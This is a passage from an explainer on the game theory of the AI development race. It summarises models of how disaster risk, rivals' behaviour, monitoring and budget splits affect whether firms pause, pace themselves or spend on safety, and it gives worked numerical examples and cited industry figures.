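In the examples so far, a firm that falls behind loses L while the winner prospers. An unsafe AI system could also harm every firm, whichever one built it. Let D be each firm's loss from such a disaster. It seems natural that firms would stop racing if D were large enough, and some of their leaders say they would like to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, according to *Racing to Ruin*, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

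Recent models of the race produce different results on whether fear of disaster would restrain anyone. They differ mainly in their assumptions about what a rival will do when a firm holds back.

### How the disaster drops out of the decision

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the source of the term "suicide region", is about two countries that are close to deploying AGI. The same reasoning applies to firms. Let s be the probability that the system is safe. The first firm to deploy pays c, then gains W if the system is safe and suffers D if it isn't. The other firm loses L if the system is safe and also suffers D if it isn't. The expected payoffs are

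deploying first: sW − (1 − s)D − c

letting the rival deploy: −sL − (1 − s)D

The term (1 − s)D is in both, so it cancels when we subtract the second from the first:

s(W + L) − c

The firm does better by deploying whenever this is positive, no matter how large D is. In Tan's own version, the second firm gets a share of the prize instead of losing L, and D cancels in the same way.

Suppose W is $2,000 billion, L is $1,000 billion, c is $200 billion and s is 80%. The table gives the expected payoffs in billions of dollars.

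| Cost of a disaster (D) | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1,400 | −800 | 2,200 |
| 10,000 | −600 | −2,800 | 2,200 |
| 100,000 | −18,600 | −20,800 | 2,200 |

In the last two rows, the firm deploys although it expects to lose money by doing so. If L is zero, as in Tan's model, the firm deploys once the prize is above $250 billion. With D at $10,000 billion, deploying is worth more than the status quo only if the prize is above $2,750 billion. The suicide region is the range between those two figures. Doubling D raises the upper figure to $5,250 billion and leaves the lower unchanged, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without delaying deployment.

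Even a firm that refused to deploy at an expected loss would deploy too early for the two firms' combined interest, because it would count only its own D, while a single owner of both firms would count D twice.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if the threat of retaliation deters its enemy. The harm from nuclear war therefore counts only against striking, and more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

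The loss from a disaster, D, can even speed up the race if a firm thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If a firm believes its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%, it will expect deploying first to lower the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. When D is $10,000 billion, that adds $1,000 billion to the advantage of going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds similar reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Two firms can each believe their own system is the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

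### When restraint makes a disaster less likely

The cancellation requires the rival to deploy an equally dangerous system, at the same moment, if the firm does not. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy with probability q, and that otherwise nothing happens. The firm should then deploy only if

sW − c + qsL > (1 − q)(1 − s)D

If the firm has any doubt that its rival will deploy (q is below 1), D affects its decision again, and a large enough D deters it from deploying. With the numbers above and D at $10,000 billion, the firm should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 21% likely to deploy. That threshold rises to 89% when D is $100,000 billion and to 99% when D is $1,000,000 billion.

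A firm also has a reason to wait when its rival is certain to deploy, but at a later date. In Tan's model, safety research multiplies the chance of disaster by e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on research and λ is its rate of progress. If λ is 0.4 a year, one more year of research lowers a 20% chance of disaster to 13.4%. A firm whose rival is a year behind, and would spend that year on safety research, should let the rival win if D is above about $34 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the United States.

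Tan defends the model by saying that it describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration as given. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and point out that a country's own choices affect whether its opponent races. The two positions differ mostly over q.

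### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

The case for racing usually treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, work out when this is true. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm, H. In the terms used for firms above, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when

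(1/2 − x)(W + L) > H

and a coordination game when H is larger. With a stake of $3,000 billion and x at 30%, accelerating alone is worth $600 billion. If it also adds ten percentage points to the chance of disaster, the game changes once D is above $6,000 billion. Both sides then prefer to hold back, provided that the other does too.

Tan's result follows from this game. If the rival accelerates, the harm H is the same whether or not the country also accelerates, so it doesn't affect the country's choice. H matters only if the rival holds back, because the country can then avoid the harm by holding back too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, which would give a country some reason to hold back even if its rival accelerates.

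In a simpler version, each side chooses only whether to build. If neither builds, neither gains or loses anything. Ignoring the cost of the project, a side that builds alone should expect a net loss when the chance of disaster is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from disaster. Even an unlikely disaster can therefore make the race a coordination game. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, its chance only has to exceed 10%, and if it would be 99 times as bad, 1%.

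L is missing from that condition because no one loses to a rival when both hold back. But it affects how sure a firm must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. In the earlier example with D at $10,000 billion and L at $1,000 billion, a firm should deploy if it sees a 21% chance that its rival will. Raising L to $5,000 billion lowers that threshold to 10%. So a firm with a large business to protect may want a joint pause and still abandon it over a small chance that its rival will deploy.

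Katzke and Futerman (2025) make the argument about states. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those same assumptions, a race would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for this kind of coordination game.

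*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that one country is ahead. In its model, a country that pauses still develops AI, slowly and with complete safety, so it can still win. A country that races is more likely to win, but its victory has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. For two level countries in a winner-take-all race where luck plays a small part, the paper's formulas imply that a joint pause is stable if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Above 8.9 times, a country should pause even if its rival races, because it might still win and so prevent a dangerous victory.

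A large lead creates a different problem. If the leading country would win 88% of the time when both are equally careful, and the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of winning, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". Trust would not help, because the laggard prefers racing even when it knows the leader has paused.

### When firms can see each other stop

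In all these games, the players choose once. *Racing to Ruin*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets two firms watch each other as they develop. Each firm's technology advances steadily until the firm stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The more advanced the leading technology is, the higher the hazard rate of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from their technology.

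If a firm's rival has stopped, one more year of development raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage but also exposes all of them to the hazard. The firm should therefore continue as long as the percentage gain is greater than the hazard rate.

Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find two limits on how far the technology goes. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed, wrongly until then, that the rival was about to stop. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too, because the rival would otherwise be taking all the risk for a gain that is no longer worth it. Neither firm therefore has to fear being left behind. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, leaving it practically a monopolist. The last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as that monopolist, because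 in their model a more advanced rival makes a firm's own progress more valuable.

An invented example shows how to calculate the limits. The hazard starts at 1% a year and doubles with every year of development. A firm's progress raises its profits by 5% a year because better AI is worth more. When the firms are level, progress adds another 15% by taking customers from the rival, and this gain shrinks as a firm gets further ahead.

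| Who decides | Stops after | Hazard rate at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of both firms | 2.3 years | 5% a year | 6% |
| Lower limit for competing firms | 3.6 years | 13% a year | 15% |
| Upper limit for competing firms | 4.3 years | 20% a year | 24% |

Fear of disaster ends the race, but later than a single owner of both firms would end it, because the single owner gains nothing by moving customers from one of its firms to the other. A higher hazard moves both stopping points earlier, whereas in Tan's model a larger D changes nothing.

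### Slow news and untrustworthy rivals

A firm that stops is worse off if its rival takes time to notice, because until then the rival keeps improving, takes customers and prolongs the risk of disaster. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium, even though both firms would have stopped if they could see each other. If detection is fast, they do stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they tend to overshoot the upper limit by a period that shrinks as detection gets faster.

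How fast detection must be depends on the danger. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 25%. The interest rate is 10%, and the hazard rate is 100% a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Racing forever stops being an equilibrium if detection takes less than 15 years on average. With a hazard rate of 55%, that limit falls to six years. Both limits are long because they assume hazards that few people would attribute to today's AI.

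Firms may also doubt that their rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type" that races whatever happens. With the same numbers, a hazard rate of 100% and an average delay of two years, there are three zones of trust:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Race until disaster, in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Either stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects |
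| Above 17% | May stop at once, and become less likely to race forever as trust grows |

In the middle zone, firms can stop together at an agreed moment, but neither would stop first. In the top zone, a firm does better by stopping first if the other seems likely to keep racing. If each firm thinks the other has a 50% chance of being rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. Firms need more trust in each other to stop when the danger is lower. With a hazard rate of 55%, the formulas give 44% as the boundary of the top zone, and the middle zone disappears.

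Better monitoring can at first make firms less likely to stop racing. Suppose the chance that the rival is rational is about 8%. When detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, the firms can still agree to stop together, because waiting to see whether the rival had stopped would be very risky. Faster detection reduces that risk. Once the average delay falls below 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops and they race until disaster. Below about seven months, the rival responds quickly enough for a firm to gain by stopping first. But even instant detection only limits the chance that two rational firms race forever to about 30%.

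This reversal happens only at certain levels of trust, so it is a weak argument against monitoring in general. But it suggests that slightly better monitoring might achieve nothing if the firms deeply distrust each other.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

An AI company can also slow down and later speed up again. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh and published that month, examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

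Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than AI can. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's technology exceeds what safety research can handle. It can then happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety research does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

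Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 40% and lowers its rival's by 20%, that safety research moves at half the full speed, and that the hazard rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of pacing, they advance an extra half-year each year, so their profits grow 10 percentage points faster (half the net gain of 20%). When the hazard rate is below 10% a year, racing is worth the risk and the firms cannot sustain pacing. When it is above 20%, constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival always races. The leader would give up 20 percentage points of profit growth (half of 40%) to avoid a larger expected loss from the hazard. Between 10% and 20%, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

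If safety research moved at three-quarters of full speed, these limits would fall to 5% and 10%. Firms give up less growth by pacing when safety research is faster, so better safety research can encourage restraint as well as make systems safer.

Whether firms pace themselves also depends on how far AI is already ahead of safety research. If the gap is large, a leader may race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long exposure to danger and a lot of lost growth. Firms in this model might therefore agree to pace themselves early on but refuse later, even though the danger has grown.

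Secret progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider labs whose rivals can see a new model only once it is deployed. A lab that secretly races during the lag before deployment builds a lead that its rivals can't remove when they find out. In the example, with future profits discounted at 30% a year, the firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about three years when the hazard rate is 15%, but only about six months when it is 11%. Above the 20% limit, they can sustain it whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal research, such as METR, which assesses the risks of AI models.

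### Why the models disagree

In Tan's model, each country makes one final decision. Once one has deployed AGI, the other can't reward or punish it, so neither has a reason to set an example. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, danger builds up while both firms are still developing, and each has time to respond to the other. Their models fit AI better if the risk comes gradually, from a series of increasingly powerful AI systems, because firms then have many chances to match one another's restraint. Tan's model fits better if the risk comes from a single secret deployment, which gives firms no such chance.

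Firms that can restart are harder to predict. In *Racing to Ruin* a firm that stops can never resume, so its rival can safely stop as well. A real pause in training would be easy to reverse. If firms could resume, Fudenberg and Koh note, the upper limit would no longer hold. A firm might continue past it because it expected its rival to start again. But the threat of resuming could also deter each firm from continuing and let both stop earlier. One equilibrium in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* works this way, with both firms pacing until either one breaks the pattern, after which both race.

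A firm may also face the risk of disaster even if it stops, because systems that already exist could cause one at any time. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the firm should then care about how fast the risk is growing, not how high it is. A severe but constant risk could not stop the race, and a higher one could prolong it, because the firms would have less of a future to protect. As in Tan's cancellation, a firm ignores harm it can't prevent.

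The models also differ in who bears the harm. Tan, RAND and Roussel and colleagues write about countries, which could lose almost everything. A company worth $4,000 billion can lose only that much, even in a disaster that costs the world $100,000 billion. With the numbers used for Tan's model, deploying would then bring the company an expected gain of $600 billion, so it would deploy even without a rival. It would do so because outsiders bear most of the harm, which is an older and more ordinary problem than the suicide region. Executives and shareholders would suffer in a catastrophe too, and they may care about more than their company's value. Hassabis and Amodei's remarks suggest that some do, though it is easy to favour a pause that one doesn't expect to happen.

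### What low odds change

A firm that doubts transformative AI will arrive should also doubt that it will cause a disaster. If the firm sees a 10% chance of arrival and a 20% chance that the system would be unsafe if it arrived, it sees only a 2% chance of disaster. But low odds of arrival shrink the expected prize in the same proportion, so they don't affect whether the danger outweighs the prize. They do affect whether investing is worthwhile, because the firm pays the full cost whether or not the technology arrives.

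The next table gives the break-even odds in the two-firm investment example if a second builder does not make the technology more dangerous. W, L and the cost are the same as above.

| What the rival does | No risk of disaster | 20% risk, D = $5,000 billion | 20% risk, D = $10,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10% | 33% | Never worth building |
| Builds | 13.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The danger greatly raises the odds a firm needs before it will build alone, but hardly changes the odds it needs when its rival is building. The small rise in the latter, from 13.3% to 16.7%, comes from the 20% chance that an unsafe system leaves no prize to win, and doesn't depend on the size of D. At odds of 20%, a possible disaster costing $5,000 billion turns the original example from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

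If a second builder does add to the danger, D affects the firm's decision even when the rival builds. Suppose the chance of an unsafe system is 10% with one builder and 20% with two. When D is $5,000 billion, the firm should join the race only at odds above 25%. When D is above $13,000 billion, it should stay out at any odds.

Low odds of AGI can also help firms cooperate over time. Abraham and colleagues extend their game to many rounds, in each of which AGI might arrive. When it is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the countries care more about what they earn in the meantime. If both earn more at the slower pace than when both accelerate, they can sustain the slower pace by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does. Firms whose extra spending mostly cancels out, as in a contest, would meet that condition, but the threat would work only if they could see what their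 rivals were doing.

A shared risk of disaster may not slow firms that earn money from every improvement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms whose profits rise with ordinary progress, whether or not AI becomes transformative, and only the danger restrains them. Suppose the hazard rate would be 15% a year if AI that dangerous is possible, and a firm thinks there is a 40% chance that it is. The firm then acts at first as if the hazard were about 6%, which is below the 10% needed to sustain pacing in the earlier example. So a firm that sells AI services but doubts that AI will become transformative has as much reason to hurry as a firm that believes it will, and less reason to be careful.

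Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing rational in more situations. When that uncertainty doubles, two evenly matched countries can sustain a joint pause once a catastrophe is 0.8 times as bad as a safe victory is good, instead of 1.6 times. But in their formula one of the two countries always wins, so the uncertainty is actually about who will win. More of it means that luck matters more and a country gains less by racing. We can therefore learn little from this result about a firm that thinks everyone might fail.

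Low odds also stop mattering when the danger is greatest, which is when a firm decides whether to deploy. The firm chose to invest when transformative AI might still have been impossible, but by the time it decides whether to deploy, somebody has nearly built it and p is close to 1. The firm has also paid for most of the project by then, so the cost that might have kept a sceptic out of the race no longer deters it.

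## How much safety spending a race can sustain

A firm's earlier choices largely settle how safe a system is before the firm decides whether to deploy it. By then, the firm has spent years dividing its staff, money and compute (computing power) between making AI more capable and making it safer. The biologists Hill and Stein studied did worse work when they hurried, and an AI firm that takes more care risks finishing second. How much safety a firm chooses depends on whether safety slows it down, costs it money, or both.

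### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that the only drawback of safety is that it slows a team down. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

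A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e the teams' enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team does not care who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

μ determines how much skill matters. Dropping all safety precautions adds 1 to a team's score. When μ is 4, the best possible team leads the worst by four times what the worst could gain by dropping all precautions.

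Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to reality, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

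ε × se/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and e are both 1, teams in a two-team race choose a safety level of 50%, and teams in a five-team race choose 20%.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to make up for their lack of skill, while strong teams can be careful. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. If everyone's capability is public, the risk depends only on the gap between the best two teams. The leader takes just enough risk that the second team would rather lose than take the greater risk needed to win. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1.

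| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In all these cases, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams and less likely when skill matters more. Teams are safest when they don't know how strong they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

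The other patterns have exceptions when enmity is lower. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, two teams have a 42% chance of disaster if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

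In the terms of the earlier examples, enmity is (W + L)/(W + D), the stake divided by the difference between winning safely and suffering a disaster. With W at $2,000 billion, L at $1,000 billion and D at $10,000 billion, it is 25%. Five teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ at 1, then have a 20% chance of disaster, compared with 80% when enmity is 1. A worse disaster makes these teams more careful because each can make its own system safer. D cancels out in Tan's model, where countries can only choose whether to deploy first. But if D is only $4,000 billion because a company can't lose more than it is worth, enmity rises to 50% and the chance of disaster to 60%.

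The finding about public knowledge is the least secure, because it assumes that the highest score always wins. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let luck play a part, so that a small lead only improves a team's chances. Teams that learn they are close to a rival in capability then cut safety to get ahead, while those that learn they are far apart relax. Emery and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads nearly always decide the race, and that it is often safer when luck matters more.

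They also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous if the loser's system can cause one too, because the loser is usually the weaker team, which takes more risks, and because each team relies partly on the other's precautions. This version is probably closer to today's AI industry, where several companies run powerful models at once.

### Splitting a fixed budget

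The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't use extra money to become safer without slowing down, or faster without taking more risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom" if it gets there. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous if it arrives.

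A made-up example simpler than their model produces the same pattern. Several equal firms share a pool of resources. If they spent all of it on speed, AGI would have a hazard rate of 40% a year. The interest rate is 10%. The winner gains $2,000 billion if its AGI is safe, a disaster costs every firm $10,000 billion, and a firm loses nothing if a rival succeeds safely. The chance of disaster is 10% if the winner has spent nothing on safety. That chance is proportional to the square of the share of the winner's budget spent on speed, so spending half on safety reduces it to 2.5%. The last column gives the average value of AGI to each firm at the time AGI arrives.

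| Firms | Safety share of each budget | Chance of disaster if AGI arrives | Expected value of AGI to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 4.5% | +$500 billion |
| 3 | 27% | 5.4% | +$95 billion |
| 5 | 22% | 6.0% | −$228 billion |
| 10 | 19% | 6.5% | −$468 billion |

As more firms join the race, each is less likely to win the prize but still suffers from any disaster. The expected value of AGI becomes negative for every firm once a fourth joins. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms in their model, and firms still race when there are more than that.

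If one of the five firms in the example stopped, it would give up its chance of the prize but still face the 6% risk from the others. Its expected loss when AGI arrived would rise from $228 billion to $603 billion. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from the authors' university (UChicago Harris 2026).

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster if there are fewer firms than the same critical number, and raises that chance if there are more. In the example, doubling every firm's budget lowers the chance of disaster from 4.5% to 4.3% with two firms and raises it from 6.0% to 6.1% with five.

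These changes are small, but they show how the reversal can happen. If AGI is worth having on average and will arrive soon anyway, a firm gains less by speeding it up further, so it can spend more on safety. If AGI is bad for the firms on average, a firm can help postpone the loss by going slowly, but the delay is shorter when its rivals have more resources, so it has less reason to hold back.

In other models, too, extra resources can make AI more or less safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper compute lowers safety if more capable systems take enough extra effort to make safe. But a large enough subsidy to a single firm can raise safety to any level the sponsor wants, because that firm can then afford both to win the race and to be careful.

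The effect of extra firms is less settled. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete by pushing an unsafe activity further, and all of them may be destroyed if it passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion in a model of divided budgets. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each lab may put a smaller share of its compute into capability research when there are more labs, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. A merger between labs therefore seems more likely to raise safety than to lower it, though how much it would help depends on how the danger arises.

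### What low odds change

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that some team will build the AI. But a firm that doubts transformative AI will arrive must weigh the cost of safety differently, because it may spend money protecting against something that never happens. The calculation below extends these models and is not a published result.

Suppose a firm considers spending one more dollar on safety. If transformative AI arrives, the dollar reduces the firm's expected loss from a disaster by b, but it also slows the firm down and so reduces its expected winnings by v. Both count only if the technology arrives, which has probability p. The firm pays the money cost, k, either way. It should keep adding safety until

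p × b = p × v + k

Dividing by p gives

b = v + k/p

The probability p that transformative AI arrives therefore doesn't affect the trade-off between safety and speed, but a low p makes the financial cost of safety matter more. If p is 10%, a dollar spent on safety has to do as much good, if transformative AI arrives, as $10 would have to do if arrival were certain. It also has to make up for the lost speed.

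In a numerical example, one of five equal firms faces a W of $2,000 billion, an L of $1,000 billion and a D of $10,000 billion. Without safety work, its system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. Spending $1 billion on safety lowers that chance by 5 percentage points, $4 billion by 10 points and $9 billion by 15 points, so each further billion achieves less. The firm has a one-in-five chance of winning, and a disaster would leave it $12,000 billion worse off than a safe victory, so each percentage point of risk removed is worth $24 billion to it if transformative AI arrives. Each billion spent on safety also slows the firm, which reduces its expected winnings by $10 billion.

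| Odds of transformative AI | Benefit the last dollar of safety must bring if it arrives | Safety spending | Chance that the firm's own system would cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $11 | $30 billion | 13% |
| 50% | $12 | $25 billion | 15% |
| 10% | $20 | $9 billion | 25% |
| 5% | $30 | $4 billion | 30% |
| 1% | $110 | $0.3 billion | 37% |

If safety work slowed the firm down but cost no money, the firm would do $36 billion worth of it whatever the odds, and its system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

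A firm with lower odds also spends less on speed, so the safety share of its budget doesn't always fall. Under the contest formula, spending on speed is proportional to the odds. When the odds drop from 50% to 10%, speed spending falls to a fifth, while safety spending in the example falls only to about a third. When they drop from 10% to 1%, speed spending falls to a tenth and safety spending to a thirtieth. The safety share is therefore likely to fall most at very low odds.

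Whether low odds of transformative AI matter depends on where the resources for safety come from. If a firm has already paid for a fixed amount of compute and divides it only between capability research and safety, more safety means slower progress but no extra expense, so a sceptical firm should choose the same split as a believer. But a firm can also take compute from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two sources, of which only taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities. In his baseline calculation, customer-funded safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule he tested that also slowed research.

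A firm afraid of losing the race should prefer to take compute for safety from its customers, because this doesn't slow it down in the race. But it would lose sales immediately, whether or not transformative AI ever arrived, so a sceptical firm is most tempted to skip this kind of safety spending.

Low odds also create a timing problem. As transformative AI gets closer, p rises towards 1 and the money cost becomes less important. The firm should then want much more safety, but it may be too late to get it. Gan assumes that safety knowledge builds up over time and that half of the usual progress needs no dedicated compute. With his numbers, quadrupling the compute for safety makes knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast. A firm that doubted AGI and so skipped two years of safety research could not easily catch up in six months if other developers' models were improving quickly.

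### Safety that protects today's products

Some safety work pays even if transformative AI never arrives. A company that stops its model from giving dangerous advice, or its agents from deleting files they should leave alone, avoids harm to its customers now. If each dollar of safety work earns back an amount a through better products, the rule becomes

b = v + (k − a)/p

In the example, suppose each dollar spent on safety earns back 50 cents. At odds of 10%, the firm spends $16 billion on safety instead of $9 billion. At 1%, it spends $1 billion instead of $0.3 billion. If safety work earns back its full cost, the odds again have no effect on safety spending, and the firm spends $36 billion even at 1%.

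Ordinary business is a more dependable source of safety spending than fear of a disaster the firm thinks unlikely, but it covers only the failures that customers can notice and care about. Research on how to control a system far more capable than any existing one might eventually improve products, but a firm that doubts such a system will be built has little reason to pay for it.

Even ordinary product safety may not reach the level that would be best for the industry. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. In his example, travel agencies use the model as a chatbot, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation. The provider first decides how much to spend on additional safety training, then bargains with each agency over the price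 of access. The agencies can then pay for more safety training themselves, and they compete for customers.

Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. Under Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell fairly close substitutes (a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), one that reduces its own accident costs gains 3.7 times as much as the industry does. Most of its gain comes from its rivals. So competition can encourage safety when customers go to the more careful firm, but a careful firm in a race to AGI may lose customers.

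However, Tsoy finds that total safety spending can fall as competition increases. Competition also lowers the agencies' profits and sales, and a business with fewer customers has less to gain from preventing accidents.

The provider may underinvest in safety because it has to pay for training before it negotiates its fees. Suppose it could spend $100 million on safety training that would save each of ten agencies $20 million. The agencies would save $200 million in total, enough to pay for the training and keep $100 million. But if the provider's bargaining power gets it 40% of the savings, it would receive $80 million and lose $20 million, so it would not invest. It would invest if it expected to receive more than half of the savings.

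Individual agencies' savings can add up to more than the industry's gain, because part of what one agency gains comes from the others. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may invest too little. He also finds that the provider invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges per token. Token prices make each use of the model more expensive, so the agencies use it less and there is less surplus for the provider to share.

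If the provider spends more on safety, the agencies cut their own safety spending by no more than the provider added, so the system that reaches the customer never becomes less safe. With many agencies, the provider may spend so much on safety that the agencies spend nothing, because one improvement to its model benefits all of them.

The model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that AI does not let any business drive the others out of the market, so it does not describe a race for transformative AI. It also has a single provider, while real developers compete, and many sell directly to the public and would suffer from their own models' mistakes. Its main lesson for the race is that a provider can gain less from safety than its customers do, even when accidents are ordinary and visible to everyone.

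### What developers spend

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-led research and development took about 12%.

The 6% covers one week at one company. It is hard to convert into money because it leaves out the compute that serves customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. If all of that had gone to research and development, and the week in July was typical, safety's share would have been about $600 million for the quarter. The true figure for safety compute must be lower, because much of Anthropic's compute serves customers. Salaries for safety researchers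 would be extra.

The 5% safety share in Gan's models is an assumed share of all compute, so it is not directly comparable with this figure. The labs in his models use 50% of their compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, so safety gets about 9% of the compute that does not go to customers. Anthropic's share in July was about two-thirds of that. If Anthropic, like those labs, used 55% of its compute for research and development, safety would get about 3.3% of its total compute.

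The 6% alone doesn't show whether Anthropic spends too little on safety. That depends on how much danger another percentage point would remove. The models use an assumed value for this, which nobody has measured. A share can also mislead when budgets are growing quickly. If a company's research compute quadruples in a year and its safety share falls from 6% to 4%, its safety compute still grows to more than two and a half times what it was. But its systems could still be less safe if the danger they pose grows even faster.

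Companies may also disagree about what safety work is. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their projects to get around it. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact classification, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research pass as safety. Under such a definition, Anthropic's share might well be smaller. As long as companies use their own definitions, there is no reliable figure for the industry's safety share, and Anthropic's can't be used as an estimate for OpenAI's, Google's, Meta's or xAI's.

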